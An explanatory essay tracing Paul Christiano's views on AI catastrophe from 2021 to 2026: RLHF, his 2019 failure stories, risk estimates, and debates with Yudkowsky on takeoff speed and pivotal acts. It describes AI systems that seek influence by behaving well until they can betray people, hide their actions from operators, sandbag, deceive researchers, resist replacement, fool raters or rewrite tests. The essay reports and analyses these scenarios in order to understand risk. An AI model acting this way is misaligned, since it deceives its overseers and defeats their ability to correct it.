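# Paul Christiano on the probability of AI catastrophe and on responsible scaling, 2021 to 2026

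## Who Paul Christiano is and what his essays assume

Paul Christiano is a researcher in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems try to do what their developers or users intend. He has a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, in statistical learning theory, the mathematics of what a program can learn from data, according to MATS's profile *Paul Christiano*. He worked on the safety team at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, from January 2017 to January 2021, according to his page *AI alignment*, and eventually led its language model alignment team. In 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley. He later became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Axios's *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*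 (2026). For much of this time he has argued in public about how likely AI is to end in disaster and what AI companies should promise to do to prevent it.

Christiano defines alignment narrowly. In a December 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he said that a system is "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what people want it to do. A system that tries to help but makes a mistake is still aligned. Many dangers from AI are also not alignment failures under this definition, such as a war that breaks out because AI has made everything move faster.

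### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives points, and adjusts itself to earn more of them. Someone has to write the formula that awards the points, which is easy for a video game and hard for a task like cleaning a table. Christiano, Leike and colleagues replaced the formula with people's judgements in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). The technique is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

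It works as follows. A program acts in a simulated world. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and marks the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the first program trains to earn high marks from the reward model. For each pair of clips the reward model produces two totals, R₁ and R₂, and the chance that the person prefers the first clip is taken to be

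e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

Two clips with equal totals each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a clip that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until these chances fit the choices people made. The researchers also allowed for a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, since people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were mixed. The method beat ordinary reinforcement learning on one driving game but never got past the first level of Qbert. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

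A small failure from the same project shows what alignment researchers worry about. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to get good ratings by placing its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the raters judge depth. They could do so because somebody could see what had gone wrong. Much of Christiano's later writing is about systems whose work people can no longer check.

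TIME, which interviewed Christiano in 2023, called him one of the principal architects of RLHF. Calling him its inventor would overstate his part. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) has six authors, from OpenAI and DeepMind among others, and lists a long line of earlier work on learning from human ratings. It describes its own contribution as scaling this approach up to modern neural networks and harder tasks. Christiano told TIME that the next step after games and simulated robots was to adapt the method to language models.

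### Why he left OpenAI, and what ARC was for

Three months after his departure, Christiano wrote in *AMA* (2021), an online question session, that he had left mainly to return to conceptual and theoretical work. He added that he would probably have gone sooner if a colleague's exit had not put him in charge of the alignment team. In 2023 he gave TIME the same main reason, calling the wish to do theory "definitely the biggest thing".

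He also gave lesser reasons for leaving OpenAI. Several of his collaborators left at around the same time to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals, so he had fewer people to talk to inside OpenAI and more outside it. He had also thought a little about policy. He believed labs would need outside pressure to act responsibly, and that it would help to have people who weren't seen as partisans of a lab. These reasons don't amount to a protest, and in the 2021 session he still recommended OpenAI to people who wanted to do applied alignment work.

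In *Announcing the Alignment Research Center*, Christiano (2021) said that he was ARC's only employee, working on theory, and that he hoped to build a small team. He saw a good chance of "big alignment improvements within the next few years", and a good chance that leading labs would use them. In the question session he described a plan to find a training method that works in practice and that labs could adopt immediately, then get it adopted by publishing it, talking to and consulting for labs, and advising the people who were putting pressure on them. He put the chance of finding a method that looks on paper as if it should align powerful systems at about 50-50, and said that colleagues mostly thought this too hopeful. By 2023 ARC was also testing models for dangerous capabilities on behalf of OpenAI and Anthropic.

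One questioner asked Christiano how his research might turn out to have been bad for the world. His answers included that he might have given "social cover" to irresponsible projects, and that alignment techniques might have made dangerous AI arrive sooner by making it more useful to its developers. He thought it much more likely that the work would not matter. His critics later raised both possible harms against him.

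### The two failure stories of 2019

AI takeover means that AI systems pursuing their own goals hold decisive power and humans can no longer stop them. Christiano explained to Filan how this could happen without any single rogue machine. In his scenario, AI systems do nearly all the world's intellectual work, with ten AI "employees" for every human, and they want something different from what their employers want. People might notice, but nobody else could do the work nearly as efficiently. By then the systems would also be able to prevent their replacement, since by default they would be running most of the militaries that mattered.

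*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), his best-known account of the process, describes it in two stories, and his later essays assume both.

The first story starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. If I want Bob to vote for Alice, I can try a thousand messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is little use for helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because I can't quickly measure whether I have succeeded. Machine learning makes the first kind of task much easier and the second only a little easier. Companies therefore get better at making a profit, eventually by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces get better at reducing complaints, eventually by suppressing them.

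People notice these problems and for a while they can correct them with better measures. But making these corrections becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so machines take over the job, and they too aim at something measurable. A country that abruptly slows down falls behind its rivals. Meanwhile people really are getting richer, and well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong. In this scenario, which Christiano called "going out with a whimper", there may be no single moment when people lose control.

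The second story concerns systems that want influence. Training tries a huge number of possible ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that wants power for its own purposes has good reason to score well, because high scores get it deployed and trusted. So training can select it as readily as it selects a system that honestly wants to do the task.

Christiano did not know how often this would happen. Many different goals make influence useful, and few match the one developers intend, which makes influence-seeking more likely. However, training changes a system gradually, so the system might settle into roughly the right behaviour before it was clever enough to benefit from seeking power. He concluded in *What failure looks like* that influence-seeking was "very plausible" by default. He also thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear nearly every time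 even if developers tried hard to avoid it.

Influence-seeking systems are hard to remove once present. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem well behaved, then seeming well behaved is the best way to gain power. Early on, the systems are useful and cause little trouble. They become dangerous when society depends on them so much that it could not recover if many failed together. An influence-seeking system may then gain more from a collapse than from continued good behaviour. A war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack sets off the first failures, which worsen the disturbance and cause more systems to fail. Christiano called this scenario "going out with a bang". He also described a quiet version, in which military leaders give an order one day and nothing happens.

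Christiano writes that both stories assume many organisations have been using AI widely for some time. If AI instead went from modest to transformative effects very quickly (a "fast takeoff"), he expected something closer to the stereotype of a sudden seizure of power, with the same basic problems occurring inside one laboratory.

Many readers missed this. The essay opens by saying that failure will probably *not* look like a powerful, malicious system taking its makers by surprise, and some took this to mean that a sudden or violent takeover was unlikely. A commenter in the 2021 discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* blamed the wording of the original draft for leading journalists to that conclusion. The essay's second story contradicts that reading, since it describes an abrupt collapse and "lots of obvious destruction". Christiano accepted that the word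 "influence" had probably misled people, because he had meant it to include control of the armed forces.

Christiano did not regard either story as an exact forecast. When he was asked in the 2021 session why humanity would have died out if AI had killed it, he described a clumsier failure than the ones in his published scenarios. Developers would not even be following best practice. Everyone would be shouting that things were going wrong, and the fatal problems would be fairly obvious, but not obvious enough for institutions to respond sensibly.

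### The estimate of 10%, and the disagreement with MIRI

In August 2019, three interviewers from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, asked Christiano how bad he thought the risk was. He answered that alignment was "like 10% doominess" (*Conversation with Paul Christiano*). When they asked what that meant, he said the future was 10% worse in expectation because of our failure to align AI.

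Christiano's 10% figure was an expected loss, which is the chance of a failure multiplied by the share of the future's value that the failure destroys. This is different from a 10% chance of extinction, since a 20% chance of losing half the future's value would also give 10%. The distinction mattered because he suspected that even a future run by unaligned AI might not be all that bad. The figure covered only the risk from misalignment. He described it as made up and "kind of a random number", and thought it would be higher if advanced AI came soon. By December 2021 his estimate to Filan was 10% or 20%, still as an expected loss.

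His reasons for not giving a probability above 10% were what he called "saving throws", after the dice rolls that let a player escape harm in a game. There may be no real problem, ordinary effort may deal with it, researchers may solve it on paper beforehand, or people may decline to build something that would destroy what they value. He put the odds that a non-trivial problem exists at about two to one, and the chance of solving it on paper at one in three or better. If those are independent, roughly 44% of the danger remains (two thirds of two thirds), so the other safeguards have to remove more than three quarters of that to reach 10%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on ordinary effort being enough and on people choosing not to build dangerous systems. Christiano acknowledged that a society too incompetent to solve the problem is also more likely to fail to agree not to build them.

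His main opponents in this argument worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who was among the first to argue that advanced AI would be lethal by default. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, explained the core of the case on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He said that if powerful AI systems do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people die as a side effect. MIRI held that such indifference was the likely result of building AI by anything like present methods. It argued that very few of the goals a system might have are the right one, and that evolution selected humans for having offspring, yet humans ended up wanting many other things. In a later interview with Persuasion, Soares gave the example of programming systems that, like the robot hand, cheat when they cannot solve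 the problem, in their case by rewriting the tests.

Christiano found these arguments only suggestive. He said that very few possible programs can do your taxes, yet programmers find one. On the evolution argument, he thought that people could probably breed friendly animals a little smarter than humans if they set out to. But anyone can check a tax return against the rules, and Christiano granted in the same interview that there may be no such test for whether an AI did the right thing, and no way to tell a system that means well from one that is pretending.

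Christiano also named evidence that would make him more pessimistic. If an AI behaved well only to gain people's trist and meant to betray them later, despite modest efforts to prevent this, that would show that what MIRI feared "really does happen". He might become almost as pessimistic as MIRI if the problem proved insoluble and the evidence of danger was no better than what MIRI already had. But he doubted the evidence would stay so weak. He expected much of it to arrive before a disaster, and thought people could do more about the danger as it became clearer. This depends on how much time passes between the first worrying systems and overwhelming ones, and Yudkowsky expected far less time than Christiano did.

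The main texts and exchanges, by date:

- June 2017: *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*
- March 2019: *What failure looks like*
- August 2019: the AI Impacts interview
- April 2021: the announcement of ARC, and the *AMA* question session
- December 2021: the interview with Filan
- 2021 to 2022: the debate with Yudkowsky over how suddenly AI would advance
- June 2022: Christiano's agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky's wider case
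- 2022 to 2023: the dispute over safety work that also helps AI companies
- April 2023: his probabilities of catastrophe
- September and October 2023: the case for responsible scaling policies
- Autumn 2026: his new estimate of the risk, and his case for slowing down

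## The debate with Yudkowsky on how suddenly AI would advance, 2021 to 2022

Yudkowsky expected takeoff, the transition from modest to transformative AI, to be abrupt. He had argued this since at least 2008, when he debated the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson thought the change would be gradual, like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano later argued for a gradual takeoff too, but for different reasons.

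On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), and the two then argued in an online chat. They continued the following week with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. MIRI (2021) published the transcript of the first discussion on 22 November.

### A test for slow takeoff

In his essay, Christiano proposes a test that anyone could apply afterwards. Takeoff is slow if world economic output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first.

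An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. In 2021 Christiano put normal world growth at 3% or 4% a year, a rate at which doubling takes around two decades. If output starts at 100 and grows by 12%, 16%, 22% and 30% in successive years, it reaches 206. If it then doubles again in the fifth year, the takeoff counts as slow, because output had already doubled over the previous four years. If growth is instead 3%, 6%, 12% and 25%, output reaches only 153, and a doubling in the fifth year makes the takeoff fast, even though growth had been visibly accelerating for years. Yudkowsky expected something more extreme than either. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he says growth would stay near 5% until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

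"Slow" is a misleading word for what Christiano had in mind. Growth of 19% is about five times the normal rate, and the test requires only four years of it before much faster growth. He also described AI research speeding up so that successive doublings take 12 months, then 6, then 3, each half as long as the one before. If that pattern held, all the later doublings would fit into the 12 months after the first.

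Tom Davidson, who built an economic model of takeoff, forecast similar speeds. He expected about three years to pass between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares his forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but which nobody would want to ski down. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives a 25% chance that the transition takes less than one year, 50% that it takes less than three and 80% that it takes less than ten, counting only cognitive work.

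### Christiano's argument from competition

Christiano's basic claim was that before anyone has an incredibly powerful AI, someone will have a slightly worse one that already changes the world a great deal. The prospect of profit makes this likely. If a company can raise a large sum to train a system that could take over the world, six months earlier someone could have raised half as much to train a system that merely transforms it, and collected enormous profits in the meantime. With many companies looking for such opportunities, few large improvements remain for one of them to find alone.

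He argued the same way about an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI. Yudkowsky pictured a system that could improve itself within days or hours. Christiano expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, with its abilities doubling in roughly a year. He saw no reason for this to happen only once AI could double its abilities in ten seconds. He also argued that a system that could cause such an explosion in a month would exist years before one that could do it in a day, so the slower explosion would happen first.

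Christiano's argument depends on people using AI as soon as it becomes useful. He accepted that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to let AI speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds. He also said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if investment jumped from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

### Thresholds and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky did not dispute that worse versions come first, but he denied that a system with 95% of the technology must have anything like 95% of the effect. His favourite example was the nuclear pile, in which each generation of neutrons sets off the next. If each generation is 0.999 times the size of the last, the reaction dies out, while in an almost identical pile with a ratio of 1.001 it grows without limit. After 10,000 generations, the first reaction has shrunk to about 1/22,000 of its starting level and the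 second has grown about 22,000-fold.

The example supports Yudkowsky's argument only if each round of an AI system's improvements to itself is short. A pile just over the threshold grows by only a tenth of a percent per generation, and it runs away quickly because each generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second. If an AI system took months over each round, it could cross the same kind of threshold and still leave people some time. Christiano also kept asking Yudkowsky why an AI system would go from almost no progress to very rapid progress with nothing in between.

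The ability to hide creates another threshold. An AI that can conceal 95% of what it does from its operators has reason to wait until it can conceal everything before it acts, because they might otherwise catch it. A small improvement in ability could therefore change its behaviour completely, with little warning to people watching that behaviour.

Yudkowsky relied most on the example of human evolution. He said chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of our effect on the world. In his view, a small change through natural selection had turned a skill at chipping stone tools and outwitting rivals into an ability to build nuclear plants. He concluded that such changes must exist and that AI developers might find one too.

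Christiano answered in his essay that evolution was not optimising chimpanzees for usefulness, and that something nobody is optimising can change abruptly as a side effect. AI companies do try to make their systems useful, so they would invest in general intelligence early, while it was still weak, and usefulness would rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that this explains why AI *might* differ from evolution but doesn't show that it will. I think he is right that a sudden jump remains possible, but Christiano's argument does remove the main reason for treating a jump like the one from chimpanzees to humans as the normal case.

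### Go and the atomic bomb

The two men tried to settle the matter by looking at past technologies. Yudkowsky's main example was AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano compared it with the earlier trend in Go programs, which had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, a standard rating of playing strength. AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero was rated about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which is 16 years' worth of progress in about five. Christiano had first estimated that DeepMind was five years ahead of the trend. After this calculation, and allowing for faster hardware and an inflated rating, he settled on about ten years, and admitted that this was "just a lot bigger than 5".

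Christiano still didn't think DeepMind's progress in Go was evidence for a sudden takeoff. Hardly anyone had spent money on Go before DeepMind arrived with a large team, and progress is easy to speed up in a field where little has been spent. He expected AI research to be one of the most heavily funded activities in the world by the time it became dangerous.

The atomic bomb was a harder case for Christiano, who called it the outer limit of what looked plausible. Even so, the Manhattan Project took years, cost tens of billions of dollars and was run by a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. Christiano expected AI to develop like computers, aeroplanes, cars, solar panels and almost every other technology, which start small and matter only after an industry has improved them. Yudkowsky answered that the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first nuclear pile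 both came from people working slightly outside the areas that attracted the most money. He thought an AI industry worth trillions could also miss the important idea.

Christiano returned to these questions in June 2022, in a list of his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky. Four of the disagreements concern sudden change. Yudkowsky often described an AI that kills everyone with nanotechnology (machines built molecule by molecule). Christiano thought that before any system could do this, others would have either killed people in more ordinary ways or transformed scientific research. He expected AI to get gradually better at improving itself through normal research and development, with no decisive moment when it became clever enough to start.

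The other two disagreements are about whether safety training would still work after the change. Yudkowsky warned about distribution shift, the difference between the situations a system meets in training and those it meets in use, because developers could train only on safe tasks and would then have to trust the system with lethal ones. Christiano expected early powerful systems to carry out large projects by combining many smaller skills, each learned with quick feedback, which would make that shift less drastic. He also doubted that abilities would rise sharply enough to break many safeguards at once.

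### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

Christiano offered to bet on any question about AI, science or technology, but he and Yudkowsky struggled to find one. Yudkowsky expected business as usual until a sudden end, and Christiano expected smooth growth, so both predicted a fairly normal next few years. Yudkowsky also believed that regulation would stop even very capable AI from earning much, which ruled out most bets about AI revenue.

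They did find a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for secondary school students, which sets six problems over two days. Christiano's first estimate for an AI gold medal by the end of 2025 was under 4%. After looking through ten years of problems he found that some years were easier than he had remembered, and he doubled it. Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded the final positions in early 2022:

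- Christiano gave less than 8% to an AI, built before the competition, being able to win gold in one of the years 2022 to 2025.
- Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano later treated this as 16% flat.
- Christiano gave less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth, under the same conditions. Yudkowsky offered no figure for this.

No money was at stake. Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano did, so if it happened he would earn one "bit" of credit in information theory, and a reader who had trusted both men equally could end up trusting him twice as much. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% was just 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano had recommended that readers adjust their trust this way, but he withdrew the recommendation after a commenter objected, since each man had thought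 about the question for only a few hours.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google announced a gold-medal result within days. Both systems solved five of the six problems and failed on the last.

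Some traders on a prediction market about the bet were unsure whether the deadline was the 2025 competition or the end of that year. Christiano clarified in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that the AI had to exist before the competition. Yudkowsky won the bet. The market eventually resolved to yes, and a commenter on the original post reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

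Christiano had written down in advance how losing the bet would change his views. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard (sudden) takeoff from 30% to 50%. A gold medal would suggest to him that progress depended more on how much engineering effort people chose to make, and less on gradual increases in model size. But he also said that the bet had little to do with whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated mathematics.

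The way the medal was won partly supports Christiano's view of takeoff, even though he lost. An AI system had reached silver-medal standard in July 2024, so a weaker version did come first. In the 2021 comments on his debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano gave only a 20% chance that a system good enough for gold would solve all six problems, and guessed that Yudkowsky would put it higher. Wei said that OpenAI had not used narrow, task-specific methods, which suggests general progress more than a special push on mathematics. The result is good evidence that Christiano underestimated how fast AI would advance, but much weaker evidence that it advances in jumps.

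Christiano had offered another bet closer to the real dispute. He put a 25% chance on automation causing four consecutive years of world economic growth above 10% before 2045. Four years of 10% growth compound to 46%, well short of the doubling in his own test. But Yudkowsky could hardly win the bet before 2045 unless the world was ending.

### The record to 2026

World output has not yet doubled within four years or within one, so Christiano's test is undecided. It has also become harder to pass. If output doubled in a single year in 2032, takeoff would count as slow only if the world economy had averaged 19% growth a year from 2028. If very powerful AI arrives within a few years, takeoff could count as fast just because businesses had no time to adopt the technology, even if it improved smoothly.

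Measures of AI ability fit the gradual view better. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index, and the best score has risen without any great jump. It went from 125.8 in March 2023 to 142.3 in December 2024, according to Epoch's page *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and reached 167 in September 2026, according to its page *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch found that the score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year, and the pace has stayed close to that since.

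Progress on individual tests looks less smooth. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best AI score was about 0.5% in March 2026, 30% in July and 63% in September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. An average of many such tests will look smooth even if each score changes abruptly, and Yudkowsky made a similar point about world output. A steady average is therefore of limited reassurance if the danger comes from one particular ability.

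Christiano's predictions about the industry have a mixed record. In 2021 he expected annual investment in AI to reach trillions of dollars before any disaster, an outcome Yudkowsky called "pretty darn prohibited" under Yudkowsky's own model. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for that year, which is short of trillions but far closer to Christiano's view than to Yudkowsky's. Christiano also predicted that the chipmaker Nvidia would lose its lead and fall behind other companies exposed to AI, but Fortune reported in August 2026 that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled to $96 billion.

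He also predicted that AI would take over AI research gradually, with a long period in which it did part of the work. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, although the company used its own models to make the ratings. The intermediate stage he predicted has begun, but such a large rise in six months leaves little time to react. By the time of the report, Christiano had said that progress was faster than he had forecast.

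None of this refutes Yudkowsky, who expected fairly ordinary progress before the break. His view is compatible with almost anything that could happen before then, so what has happened so far is little evidence for it either.

### Whether the dispute matters

Some readers of the transcripts questioned the point of the debate, since both men thought unaligned AI could end in catastrophe and seemed to disagree only about what the last few years before it would look like. Yudkowsky partly agreed. His response to a scenario in which AI doubled the economy first was "SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES." Christiano told him that the danger from misaligned AI was almost unrelated to the speed of takeoff, except that a fast takeoff makes early preparation more valuable.

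That exception matters in practice because Christiano's hope that clear evidence of danger would come before a disaster depends on AI's abilities rising gradually. If they rise suddenly, people have to solve the problem mostly by foresight, and a small group with a secret could matter more than the largest companies. Christiano's later proposal, that companies should commit to stronger protections when tests reveal a dangerous ability, only works if the tests can catch that ability before it does serious harm.

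Time helps only if people use it, and Yudkowsky was more pessimistic than Christiano about whether they would. Christiano predicted in his essay that the world would probably be "freaking out" before the most powerful systems arrived. Yudkowsky pointed to Covid, saying that rich countries had seen the pandemic coming in waves for more than a year but did not scramble to build more factories once they had most of their own vaccines.

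## What he accepted and rejected in Yudkowsky's case, June 2022

Christiano was not much more hopeful than Yudkowsky about how governments would behave. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he wrote that in 2019 he had given even odds that humanity would rise to a new problem with very high stakes, and that Covid had lowered his confidence. The essay lists 19 agreements with Yudkowsky and 27 disagreements, most of them stated without argument, and ends with a judgement on how Yudkowsky reasons.

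Christiano was replying to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gives 43 numbered reasons why artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do more or less any intellectual work, would kill everyone. Yudkowsky set a low bar for success. He said he would accept a method that let a powerful system perform one world-protecting task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thought the problem was solvable in principle, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. Without the textbook, he expected them to run out of time and get only one try.

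### What Christiano conceded

Christiano agreed that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking power from humanity. He thought this much more likely than people destroying themselves with weapons or other physical technology. He also thought the takeover could well be an abrupt coup, with little opportunity to resist. Letting AI control weapons might hasten it, but he thought a world where AI only does research was less than a year away from one where it controls everything.

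He also expected AI to become far more capable than people, with no natural obstacle near human level. He thought that once AI had a large effect on the world, it would probably take years, and possibly months, to make the world unrecognisable. When one reader found this hard to reconcile with his forecasts, Christiano explained that he was counting from the point when AI had done something like raise world output by 10%, and that in 2022 it was nowhere near that. He put the chance of a "singularity", a transformation on the scale of an economy that doubles every year or two, at about 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

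He conceded almost as much about politics. He accepted that there may be no moment when everybody recognises the danger, and that experts may still disagree when AI systems already pose a real risk of extinction each year. Even if experts agreed, he thought the response might be useless. An agreement not to build powerful AI would need a kind of international cooperation that has often failed even when the stakes were clearer and the temptation to cheat was weaker.

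Some readers thought this too gloomy. One pointed out that early responses to Covid ranged from very poor to quite competent, so failure is not inevitable. Another answered that Covid was the easier problem, because masks and closed borders worked, governments had experience with similar diseases, and a virus cannot plan against the people fighting it. The first reader replied that AI, unlike Covid, might threaten states themselves, which could make governments act.

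People usually solve technical problems by building something, watching it fail and fixing it. Christiano's most damaging concession is that alignment may not get solved this way. Companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving it, so nothing forces them to solve it until it is too late. A commenter on *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* disagreed with both men, arguing that nobody can sell an AI system for running a power grid if it keeps doing unsafe things. That argument applies to failures that customers notice, but not to a system that behaves well for as long as it needs people's trust.

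Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky on several technical points. He doubted that anyone could build a scoring system that he would be happy for an arbitrarily clever AI to maximise, but he had more hope for methods in which the scoring system becomes cleverer along with the AI it scores. He also agreed that a system trained to earn points need not end up wanting them, as in his own 2019 story of systems that score well in order to gain influence.

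He also accepted that training teaches a system how the world works more reliably than it teaches the system to be kind. A system trained to copy a person who is trying to be nice may pick up a general habit of niceness, but Christiano thought it would more likely eventually learn to predict whatever process produced the examples, including the person's mistakes. One commenter accepted the general point but said the outcome would depend on the system and how it was trained.

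Christiano also agreed that no existing plan was likely to work without major revision, and that many safety projects avoided the main difficulties because researchers tend to choose problems they can solve. Scientists in other fields often pick questions they can just barely answer, but people chose alignment because it was important, so nobody has made sure that it can be solved.

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that people who think the situation is hopeless shouldn't assume that alignment will turn out to be easy and plan for that, because they would probably guess wrong about *how* it was easy. He recommended trying to raise the log odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of success. On this scale, going from 1% to 2% counts for as much as going from 50% to about 67%, so improving a very poor chance is still worthwhile.

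Christiano accepted most of Yudkowsky's account of why AI could be lethal, but not his near certainty that it will be. Six months earlier, Christiano had estimated an expected loss of 10% or 20% of the future's value. Their estimates differed mostly because they disagreed about what people could still learn and do beforehand.

### Learning before the critical try

Yudkowsky argued that alignment has to work the first time a system is capable of killing everyone, because nobody gets a second attempt. Researchers can experiment on weaker systems first, but he expected those experiments to miss much of what matters, because a smarter system has options that a weaker one lacks. Some problems may appear only when a system really could defeat its makers and correctly predicts that it could.

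One of Yudkowsky's examples is a system that changes its behaviour to look more aligned than it is. He supposed that about half of all alignment problems naturally appear after this one, in systems that may already be deceiving the people studying them. Researchers could try to produce these later problems early, in the laboratory, but they would have to foresee all of them, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still worked on the dangerous system. He did not expect them to manage all this.

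Christiano said that Yudkowsky often conflated two claims: that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can learn nothing useful from experiments and failures before it. He accepted the first and rejected the second. As ways to learn before that try, he pointed to small models of alignment failures, unanswered theoretical questions, and standards for understanding the inside of a network that nobody could yet meet. He thought the lack of a second try makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, which can press ahead without solving it, but not so much harder for science.

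On deception, Christiano answered that the order of the problems barely matters. He reasoned that people will die if they fail to solve deception, whatever else they discover, and can go on to study the other problems if they succeed. This argument holds only if researchers know whether they have solved deception. A method might teach a system to hide its deception better, and researchers would then study the remaining problems with a system that was still misleading them. Christiano had already granted in the 2019 interview that there might be no way to tell a system that means well from one that is pretending.

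Yudkowsky also imagined systems that hide how capable they are and wait. Christiano thought training would prevent this. Gradient descent changes a network in many small steps towards better scores, so if developers keep rewarding impressive results, training selects strongly against any system that holds back.

A later critic who leaned towards Yudkowsky's side found a gap in this argument. Developers may train a system on a subject with plenty of data and then use it on one with very little. Training pushes the system to do well on the first subject, but the system could deliberately fail on the second. Programming could be the first kind of subject and alignment theory the second, because anyone can run a program to see whether it works.

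### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky did not think careful developers could save the world just by building safe AI, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing their methods. He estimated that two years after the leading developer gained the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too. A system too weak to be dangerous would not stop them. He therefore thought the leader had to carry out a "pivotal act", his term for a single action with powerful AI that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous one.

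Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act was to burn all the GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He did not recommend it, but used it because it needs roughly as much power as the real candidates, or slightly more, and he thought those were too far outside accepted opinion to discuss. He also argued that no weak pivotal act exists, because if a harmless system could solve the problem, people could probably solve it without AI, and they can't.

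Christiano thought it was misguided to look for a single decisive act. He argued that aligned AI systems can reduce the danger in several ways, none of which has to be decisive on its own. They can speed up alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and use up what he called the "free energy" that an unaligned system might otherwise grow on, which presumably includes easy profits and poorly defended computers. He thought that the search for a decisive act produced unrealistic stories about the future and a false picture of what AI companies should do.

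Christiano also thought the search for such acts was dangerous. Many of those Yudkowsky discussed require a company to gain overwhelming physical power and then use it for something limited, such as restricting powerful computers. A company with that much power could dictate anything else it liked, and governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how hard it would be for a company to take over the world in secret, how strongly states would respond, and how toxic such a plan is.

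The alternative is to persuade governments to adopt the same restrictions. Christiano admitted that success would be historically unusual. But Yudkowsky believed that building an AI powerful enough for a pivotal act would almost certainly kill everyone. Christiano thought political success much more likely than the overall chance Yudkowsky gave humanity of surviving, so even on Yudkowsky's assumptions it was odd to prefer the company's route. Preferring it would require great confidence about how governments work, and Christiano saw no sign that Yudkowsky knew enough to justify that confidence.

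Christiano's case against the plan is stronger than his case for the alternatives. Better research, clear warnings and fewer easy targets all help, but none of them permanently stops a reckless developer. In an online discussion of the list, one of Yudkowsky's defenders complained that researchers had for years avoided the obvious question of who would stop the spread of AGI, and how, if several groups could build it and one mistake would be fatal. Another participant replied that many researchers expected no single group to be far ahead. They expected aligned projects to stay in front, catch failures early and spread good methods, so nobody would need a sudden act. The disagreement about pivotal acts therefore depends heavily on the earlier disagreement about takeoff.

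The critic who leaned towards Yudkowsky also disliked the term and preferred to speak of a defence system against unaligned AI. This wording leaves open what form the defence takes but keeps Yudkowsky's requirement that somebody build an aligned AI strong enough to provide it.

### AI as an alignment researcher

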